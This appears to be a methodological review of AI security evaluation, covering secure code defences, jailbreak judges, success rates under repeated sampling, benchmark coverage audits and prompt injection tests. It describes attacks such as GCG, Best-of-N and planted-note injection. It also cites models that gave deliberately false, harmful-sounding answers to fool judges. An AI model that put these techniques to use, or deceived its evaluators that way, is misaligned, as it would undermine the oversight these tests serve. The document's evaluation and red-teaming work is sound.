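If a study measures only security, a defence can score better by breaking programs. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this had inflated the reported results of three published defences.

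Sven steers the model towards secure code by placing a set of learned numbers in front of the prompt. SafeCoder trains the model further on security examples. PromSec changes only the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, Bandit scans it for weaknesses, and a separate network repairs a graph of the code. The repaired code becomes the basis for a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until Bandit finds no weaknesses or the attempts run out.

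Tessa and colleagues started with each defence's own measure of security and had GPT-4o alter the text around the code. One change reversed any security advice, turning an instruction to validate inputs into an instruction not to. This lowered Sven's rate of secure code by 13 percentage points, from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. Rewriting the comments as a beginner's questions lowered Sven's rate by 9 points and SafeCoder's by fewer than 3. Removing all but one comment lowered SafeCoder's rate by about 2 points.

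PromSec's rate started at 88% and rose whatever Tessa and colleagues changed, to 94% with comments that recommended insecure practices and to 98% with added code that never runs. They thought difficult inputs might be triggering extra rounds of repair, but they also suspected the measure, because Bandit was used both to guide PromSec and to evaluate it.

They then gave all three defences tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark that tests function and security together. The table shows percentages of all requested outputs, including those that a defence failed to produce.

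| | Sven | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL alert | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| No Bandit alert | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Passes the tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Passes the tests, security advice reversed | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Passes the tests, beginner's questions | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

In one typical failure, CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all passed a PromSec program as secure, but it crashed as soon as the tests ran it because it was written to handle a web request in the wrong format. The tests can also fail a program that is secure and does most of what the user wanted. Another PromSec program created an encryption key properly, but in a script instead of the function the task had named. The tests couldn't find the function, so they counted the program as broken.

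The paper says that analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This ratio compares code without alerts to code that is both secure and working, so much of the gap comes from broken programs rather than flaws the analysers missed. But the paper understates how many "secure" outputs don't work, because its figures of 37% to 60% are shares of all requested outputs. Among outputs without a CodeQL alert, the figures in the table imply that at least 44% were broken for SafeCoder, 50% for Sven and 59% for PromSec.

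The paper's "consensus" rates have a more serious problem. They are supposed to count only code that passes the tests and the checks by both analysers and GPT-4o, but at 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, they are higher than the rates for the tests alone. That is impossible if the code had to pass every check. The headline finding that secure, working code falls to between 3% and 17% under altered prompts uses the same measure. The range is 1% to 5% in the test results, which are a better guide.

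All three defences ran on models that were old by 2026, which may explain some of the broken code. Lunghi and colleagues tried PromSec with newer models on 140 CodeSecEval tasks. PromSec reduced the share of working programs from 72.9% to 37.1% with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but only from 82.6% to 81.0% with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The analysers still missed most of the insecure programs from the better model. Without any defence, 62% of DeepSeek's working programs failed a security test, and Semgrep and Bandit flagged about 4% of those.

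### Checking what an agent did

An agent's security failures are often actions, which a program can detect by comparing files or a mailbox before and after the run, or by searching the command log. AIShellJack's command matching, for example, was about 99% accurate. Checking only the agent's final reply would miss harmful actions the agent didn't mention, and might count ones it reported but never carried out.

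The program detects only the effects it was written to check for. If it checks for an email to a particular address, it will miss an agent that sends the same data through a web form. It may also count something the user wanted as a successful attack. For example, the mailbox looks the same whether the user asked the agent to mark all marketing messages as read or the agent obeyed a planted instruction to do so.

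Unfinished actions are harder to classify. In the competition scenario with the contract deadline, suppose the agent marks the message as read but still mentions the deadline in its summary. The attack would count as a success if the test checked the mailbox, but not if it checked the summary. This choice can noticeably change the results, as with AIShellJack, which counted partly completed actions as successes.

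The stated security property should determine whether the response is a failure. The agent failed if the property is that it never acts on planted text, but not if the property is that the user hears about every urgent email. The property also matters when an agent tries to delete a folder but lacks permission, because the model obeyed the attacker but the system blocked the deletion. Recording how far each attack got, as CARI does, lets readers apply either standard.

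### Answers that comply without helping

Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, a pupil who tricks the tutoring bot into answering 7 × 8 has succeeded even if the bot replies 54, a wrong answer that doesn't help the pupil.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents an evaluator that scores both whether the model was willing to answer and whether the answer was useful. In its comparison with human judgments, existing automated evaluators greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

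Mu (2026) describes a version in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* in which a refusal scores zero and a judge rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. This handles vague answers better than wrong ones. The bot could still have scored well with a detailed calculation that ended in 54. An attack plan with a fatal mistake could also score well, particularly if the judge lacks the expertise to spot it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research which found that many supposed jailbreak successes were invented or useless. It also cites research in which models gave deliberately false answers that sounded harmful enough to fool the judges.

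A tester can check whether a plan works by running it somewhere safe. The original SecCodePLT gave models a command line in a simulated company network and checked whether each stage of an attack worked, with 50 attempts per stage. At the two most dangerous stages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94% and 90% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 8% and 10%. Only GPT-4o completed a whole attack, and it rarely did so. Counting only refusals would therefore make GPT-4o look extremely dangerous, although neither model completed enough attacks to cause much concern. A plan that doesn't work is still a failure of safety training, since the model tried to help, but it is poor evidence that the model makes attackers more capable.

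### How reliable judges are

The 2026 evidence on judges looks contradictory. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. StrongREJECT's method agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, agreed most often, at 92.3% and 95.2%.

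High agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time on the second set. Only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were successes, so a judge that marked every answer "failed" would have agreed 78% of the time. When JailbreakBench's judge reported a success, it was right 64.7% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes judges as barely better than chance. It compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several kinds of attack. On answers to plain harmful requests, for example, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. The same classifier scored 88.3% on one of Mu's sets.

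Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how they selected answers. The coin-flip result is based only on answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This left out clear refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept every answer that had fooled one judge and might well fool others. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to a normal mixture of answers. But nearly four in five of the reported successes were false, since human labellers considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round). The labellers weren't strict about quality either, since they counted harmful code as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

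Some of those answers came from Best-of-N, an attack that varies a prompt up to 10,000 times and keeps the most harmful-looking answer. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one response reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. Best-of-N can therefore seem to succeed through the judge's mistakes alone, which distorts comparisons with attacks that make fewer attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

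Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests in the coin-flip data, the four judges were almost unanimous but wrong. In other studies, judges disagreed considerably. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges' success rates for the same attacks differed by about 30% on two of its target models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges.

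The subject and style of an answer also affect how reliably judges assess it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges respond to superficial features, and that those which agree most with people aren't necessarily the hardest to mislead. In one test, adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

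More encouragingly, in a check of 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. It seems reasonable to use a judge to sort large numbers of answers, as long as people check a sample from the same attacks and targets, including some answers the judge passed.

### Human experts and flaws that nobody can reach

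Most of these accuracy figures treat human labels as correct, but people disagree as well. For the RiskyPy tasks, Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced software engineers label 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on 33, or 66%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

One engineer called 30 of the programs secure and the other 17, so the expected chance agreement was 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66, or about 0.47. That makes $\kappa$ about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge for those tasks agreed with the engineers 74% and 72% of the time, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. Its standards seem to have fallen between theirs, and the higher agreement doesn't make it a better expert than either.

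Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers reached a $\kappa$ of 0.94 on the 108 programs that both examined, though this figure may reflect their ratings after they discussed their disagreements. Their task was also easier, because they only had to decide whether a program contained one named weakness, while the engineers had to decide whether it contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Reviewers agree more often on the narrow question, but a program that passes may have other flaws.

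The engineers disagreed mostly about strictness. In 15 of the 17 cases, the same engineer considered the program secure. Two such people could easily disagree about a flaw that nobody can currently reach. Suppose the user lookup pastes text into its database command, but the only text it receives is a department name from a fixed menu. An analyser would probably flag the function, but an exploit test would find nothing because an attacker cannot supply the text. A strict expert might call the function insecure, while a lenient one might accept it because the menu makes it safe for now.

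Someone studying the model's habits should probably count this function as a failure, because a later developer might connect it to a search box, where it would be dangerous, but someone assessing the finished application shouldn't count it as an exploitable vulnerability. The expert or judge needs to see the whole project to decide whether the function is exploitable. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out that a judge that sees a single file can miss a defence in the configuration or in helper code elsewhere. A tester can report both results by recording the weakness and its exploitability separately.

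## Comparing methods and models by success rate and coverage

If one jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of the goals and another on 40% against the same model, those two numbers alone don't establish that the first method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues start from a similar case and argue that comparisons of success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Comparisons of coverage have a similar weakness, because coverage depends on the list the tester counts against.

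### What a success rate estimates

A tester tries a limited number of attacks but wants to draw conclusions about others, such as those future attackers will use. The measured success rate therefore estimates an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for future patients.

That probability is defined only once someone specifies a threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues define the threat model as covering the attacker, the goals attackers pursue, how often they pursue each, and what counts as success. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result. Changing any of these changes the probability, even if the model stays the same.

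Two success rates can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. A drug trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. It would fail the second if doctors recorded every death in one group but missed some in the other. Enrolling more patients would fix neither problem. Similarly, a confidence interval shows how much a success rate might vary by chance, but not whether these conditions are met.

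Precise measurement is useless if failure is badly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who defines failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure this perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

Two studies rarely follow the same procedure, and these conditions don't require them to. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but the results could still be comparable if both versions used the same definition of toxic speech. A comparison can also be misleading even when the procedure is identical, for instance if developers trained the newer of two models on the test prompts. The conditions don't apply to red teams that only want examples of failures.

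### One attempt against 392

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The generation exploitation attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues, who devised generation exploitation, reported that it succeeded on 89% of prompts with Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG.

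Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these figures measure different things. Generation exploitation collected 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. GCG refined its string over 500 steps, but the target then gave only one response. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single response does.

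If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98. A prompt that works on only 1% of single attempts will almost certainly count as a success if it gets 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from different steps of its search. The published figures don't show which method would have the higher success rate under that rule.

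They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature much earlier. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 attempts were enough to turn many of those small chances into successes. (For the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate did rise more noticeably with temperature.)

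Repeated attempts can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, against a baseline of sending the plain prompt once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 31%, the best jailbreak had 88%, and most of the others had less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

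The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The true figure may be lower than 83%, because 50 responses give a judge 50 chances for a false positive, and text generated at such a high temperature can be garbled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model might resist resampling far better. Anyone who allows an attack 50 attempts should still compare it with 50 attempts using the plain prompt.

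### Why rankings depend on the number of attempts

Giving every method the same number of attempts makes a comparison fairer, but the number chosen can determine which method scores higher. Suppose two methods try to get the answers to ten word problems from the tutoring bot, which has instructions not to give them. Method A always succeeds on two of the problems and never on the other eight, so its success rate is 20% for any number of attempts. Method B has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any problem, so it trails Method A after one attempt, at 10%, but leads after three, at 27%, and reaches 79% after fifteen.

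Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal like this with two published attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt was ahead by 15 attempts. They explain such reversals by the way the chance of success is spread over the goals, which they describe with a beta distribution, the kind that ASTRA uses to choose its next branch. If $R_n$ is the success rate within $n$ attempts, then for a larger number $N$

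$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{c}$$

where $c$ is small if many goals have almost no chance of success. Suppose two attacks both succeed on 60% of goals within 100 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the formula predicts 84% for an attack with $c = 0.4$ but only 68% for one with $c = 0.1$. Using 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000, Feng and colleagues had an average error of 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each failure.

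Success rates depend on the setting as well as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attack had the same 17.8% chance on each attempt, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so the model must have been much more vulnerable in some cases than in others.

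A single number for this model could therefore be anything from 0% to 78.6%. VentureBeat also compared what developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic reported rates for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on its own connector test, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. A customer couldn't have ranked the three from those documents.

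### Judges that make different mistakes

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, two success rates can differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Let $a$ be the true share of responses that are security failures. The judge flags a share TPR of the real failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe responses (its false positive rate). The success rate it reports is, on average,

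$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, each with $a = 0.5$, for which a judge reports 60% and 46%. The error rates in this table would produce those figures:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real failures flagged (TPR) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged (FPR) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
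| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The judge flags responses from the first system more readily, which creates a false 14-point gap between the two systems. Its accuracy is 80% on both, so readers couldn't tell that the gap was false from a report that gave only accuracy.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the reported rates were multiplied by the judge's precision to correct for false alarms. This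 correction doesn't add back failures that the judge missed, so it can still underestimate the success rate of an attack whose successes are hard to recognise.

The equation above can be rearranged to correct for both kinds of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a long-established formula from medical screening:

$$\hat a=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

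For the first system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, and for the second (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60. Both equal 0.5.

The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled, and those estimates have their own sampling error. With $m_1$ labelled failures, $m_0$ labelled safe responses and a very large test set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{a^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/m_1+(1-a)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/m_0}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

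With 100 labelled responses of each kind per system, each corrected rate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between the systems has a margin of about 13 points. The correction removes the false gap, but the tester could easily miss a real gap of ten points. Fixing this would take more human labels or a better judge, not more test prompts. The labels also have to come from the systems and attacks being compared, because the judge's error rates may differ on others.

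Ordinary significance tests don't detect this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated judges that favoured one side. Uncorrected tests found differences that did not exist, while tests corrected with human labels kept the rate of these false positives close to the intended 5%.

### Harmful prompts that break no policy

Even a perfect judge would give misleading results if the prompts didn't ask for anything forbidden. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. One prompt on adult content asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the policies that would forbid answering it.

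Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. For one prompt, an answer would clearly have broken the policy. For two it clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, so the model can truthfully answer yes without writing any. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as evidence that the models failed to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

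The 83% from resampling comes from the same 160 prompts, so some of the responses counted as successes were probably acceptable answers. This makes 83% a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 was. The problem doesn't affect the comparison with the 88% in the same way, because both figures include the same flawed prompts.

Comparing categories is a related problem for tests built from a taxonomy. A higher success rate for crime than for adult content might mean that the model is weaker on crime, or only that the crime prompts were harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The gap between initial access and exfiltration in AIShellJack's results for Cursor may likewise reflect how difficult the tasks are. Comparing categories makes more sense if the prompts are a sample of what users really send, because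 the rates then measure how often the model fails on each kind of request in ordinary use. They still don't show which kind the model is inherently worse at.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Small differences between models need large test sets. To detect a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard approximation for the number of prompts per model is

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

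where $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2$ is about 6.18 for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 155 prompts per model. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,679, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that halving only 22.6% of the time. Sending the same prompts to both models and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually lowers the number required, because both models face the same easy and hard prompts. Prompts that share a template raise it, as with the crossed lists of goals and framings.

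The report also has to state what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported responses worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 responses, but the card didn't give the number of bad responses. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would get a bad response. Kaur treats a whole adaptive attack as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the result look far more certain than it is.

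An attack can succeed often and still be of little use for comparing models. One that breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of strong ones hardly separates the two groups, while one that breaks 40% and 5% separates them quite well.

### An audit of what benchmarks cover

A benchmark can compare two models fairly and still leave out most kinds of attack. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues tried to measure how much public benchmarks leave out. They took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo and had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack on models in use, ignoring attacks on training. Merging duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks.

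Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy has 507 categories. They based 401 of these on attacks from the papers and the other 106 on the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats. They placed every category in a grid with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the defence the attack bypasses. For example, obfuscation gets past input filters, cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards designed for text, and other attacks exploit the model's internals.

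The table shows the number of categories in each cell and the benchmarks that test it: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

| Attacker's aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
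| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together test at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. The audit also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which cover no additional cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three main benchmarks don't overlap. HarmBench is the only one of the three that tests cells the others don't.

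The empty bottom row is probably the most useful finding. One published attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. The operator pays for those tokens, but a benchmark that checks only the content of answers would record no failure. Testing this row would require measuring cost and delay, not just adding prompts to existing benchmarks.

### What the 25% depends on

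The 25% is coverage by testing, and it changes a great deal with the way of counting.

| What is counted | Tested | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including partly tested ones | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Cells, fully tested only | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Cells, leaving out model internals | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Categories that lie in a tested cell | 409 | 507 | 81% |

Leaving out attacks involving model internals seems reasonable for prompt-based testing, since many of them need access that an ordinary user doesn't have. Iyer and colleagues reject the last way of counting because it gives most weight to the attacks that researchers have studied most, whether or not those are the most dangerous. But giving every cell equal weight treats disrupting a service with disguised text, which has one category, as equal to bypassing safety training with disguised text, which has 125.

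The 81% figure also makes coverage look higher than it is, because a benchmark gets credit for a whole cell after testing a few of its categories. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 categories, but it has only 18 attack methods, so it can't have tested most of those categories. The MLCommons benchmark similarly has complete coverage at one level of its taxonomy and partial coverage at the next.

The taxonomy has no categories in the grid cell for extracting information through indirect injection, although two well-known benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test such attacks. Iyer and colleagues describe the empty cell as a gap in the literature they collected, but given these benchmarks, it more likely results from how the audit assigned its categories. Some of the other empty cells may have the same cause.

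The columns also mix how an attack is written (persuasion and obfuscation) with how it is delivered (indirect injection). A persuasive note planted in an email fits two columns but can go in only one. As a result, InjecAgent and AgentDojo look identical in the grid. PIAtlas separates them clearly, because only AgentDojo's templates contain social engineering.

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen different rows and columns. They argue that merging columns couldn't fill the bottom row, because no benchmark tests anything in it. The empty row is therefore a more robust finding than the 25% figure, which would rise if they merged columns and fall if they divided them.

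### How well the audit was validated

Iyer and colleagues checked 200 of a model's classifications and judged 92% correct. This figure depends on how strict the reviewer was. When two experts separately coded 115 attacks, one accepted 92% of the model's labels and the other only 72%, usually because the stricter expert preferred a more specific category in the same branch. The experts agreed on the cell for 86.1% of the attacks and on the category for 70.4%.

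Claude Opus 4.6 also classified the 200 attacks. Its labels matched Gemini's on the row for 94.5% of them, on the cell for 80.5% and on the exact category for 63.0%. The grid is therefore fairly reliable for an attacker's aim, less reliable for the defence an attack gets around, and weak for individual categories. Classification errors affect the number of categories in each cell more than the 25% figure, because people placed the benchmarks in the grid by reading their documentation.

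The extraction step found 76 of the 85 attacks that an expert identified in 13 papers. The nine it missed were all little known, so the taxonomy may underrepresent unusual attacks. The database of papers is also incomplete. It contained only eight of the 26 papers within its scope that an independent survey cited. The taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the database had cited them.

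### One attack with 29 names

To count attacks, reviewers have to recognise when two papers describe the same one. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, under 11 names in 259. A reviewer who counted names would count GCG 29 times, and a benchmark that included the same attack under several names could seem more varied than it is.

Merging the names took more than 50 hand-made groups of variants, along with rules to keep GCG from being merged into general terms such as "gradient-based". Merging too much hides differences between attacks. Sixty of the 507 categories contain ten or more distinct attacks. The largest, for altered images, contains 126, and a tester who tried one of them could report the category as covered.

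Names for success rates are just as inconsistent. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for at least two quantities. In one paper, a goal counts as achieved if any attempted prompt works. Another reports the highest success rate achieved by any single jailbreak template. If one template works only on the first half of the goals and another only on the second half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

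### What a fair comparison holds fixed

What has to stay the same depends on what the tester is comparing.

| Comparison | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Two models | Goals, attack procedure, budget, tools, safeguards, definition of failure |
| Two attack methods | Goals, exact target and settings, attacker's access, budget, rule for combining attempts |
| Two categories of attack | Difficulty of the prompts, or a sampling method that reflects real use |
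| Two test sets by coverage | Taxonomy and version, level of detail, minimum number of tests per category, labelling procedure |

With an adaptive method, the tester can hold only the procedure and budget fixed. To find out whether a weakness carries over from one model to another, the tester has to use the same prompts on both.

Methods given the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computation. One GCG attempt may follow hundreds of computing steps, while resampling a response takes almost no computation. Giving each method the same amount of computation, as the comparison of AutoPI with most of its rivals does, avoids this problem. Counting attempts is better when the target limits or monitors requests, and measuring computation is better when the attacker can prepare in private. A study could report both.

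A fair comparison also requires preparing each attack under the same conditions. An attack has an advantage if it was tuned on the prompts used to score it rather than on other prompts, or if it can use a different text for each goal rather than a single template. The tester should either remove these differences or report them as part of the threat model.

A judge's error rates may differ between systems or attacks, so comparing success rates can be misleading even when the same judge scores every response. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates separately for each system or attack and correcting the success rates where the differences are large. They also recommend checking beforehand that an answer to each prompt would count as a failure.

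Readers can rarely correct an unfair comparison from published averages alone. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. If a study publishes the goal, category, settings and verdict of every attempt, readers can recalculate the success rate for the number of attempts they care about and the coverage under a different taxonomy.

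## What must be shown before a test result counts as a security-relevant failure

A flagged response shows only that one success check returned a positive result for one text. Concluding that a product has a security problem takes several more steps, each of which can fail separately.

### Six premises

Suppose a tester plants a note in an English document, written in another language, that asks an office assistant to add the answer to 7 × 8 to its summary. The assistant adds 56, and the tester reports that translated instructions can hijack it. The report depends on six premises:

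1. The prompt belongs to the category that the tester filed it under.
2. Someone in the threat model could plausibly send it.
3. The response breaks a stated security property.
4. The failure is due to whatever the test claims to vary.
5. The failure survives the safeguards of the deployed product and has a consequence.
6. The result holds beyond the prompts tested.

Any of these claims could be false. The note might also have claimed to be urgent, and that might be why the assistant complied. The office might never open documents from outsiders. Nobody may have told the assistant to ignore requests inside documents, or it might solve every sum it sees, whoever wrote it. The finished product might ask the user before changing a summary, and an extra 56 in the summary harms nobody. The trick might work only in that language or that document.

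### Existence claims and frequency claims

One confirmed case is enough to prove an existence claim, such as "a planted note can hijack this assistant." A frequency claim, such as "planted notes hijack this assistant 8% of the time," also requires a defined set of notes and a fair sample from that set.

To confirm a case, someone has to read the response and repeat the attack, because a judge that sees enough harmless responses will eventually flag one by mistake. The sender, the security property, the cause and the consequence still matter. Whether the prompt was in the right category hardly matters, and the attack doesn't have to work on other documents.

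Testing can't establish the opposite claim, that no attack works. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and that limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 300.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting problems, uses a standard between the two. Attacker text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This keeps out flukes, since a text that works 10% of the time has only about a 1 in 600 chance of succeeding at least five times in ten trials. But an attacker who could send that text in 50 emails would have a 99% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The threshold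 is reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but a text that falls below it may still be dangerous.

### Whether the prompt fits its category

A category label usually records what the tester told the generator to write, which may differ from what it wrote. In AutoPI's sweep, 73% of the successful texts matched their labels. Suppose the same share of prompts in an obfuscation category actually use obfuscation, and that those prompts succeed 10% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. The category's reported success rate would be 0.73 × 10% + 0.27 × 50%, or about 21%, which is about twice the true rate for obfuscation.

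Checking the finished prompts answers this objection. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues discarded prompts whose transformation was invalid or incomplete and replaced them using another attack from the same category. Blind labelling, as in the AutoPI study, can also catch a valid prompt that belongs in a different category.

### Whether anyone would send it

Test attackers often know more than real ones and can make more attempts. One way to assess this gap is to ask what access an attack requires. Maloyan and Namiot describe three levels of attacker for coding assistants. A content injector can put text in public places, such as code comments, bug reports and web pages. A tool publisher can also release extensions for the assistant, and a network attacker can also intercept traffic. None of them can change the assistant's system prompt or reach the developer's machine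 directly. A test that plants text in a public project requires only the lowest level of access.

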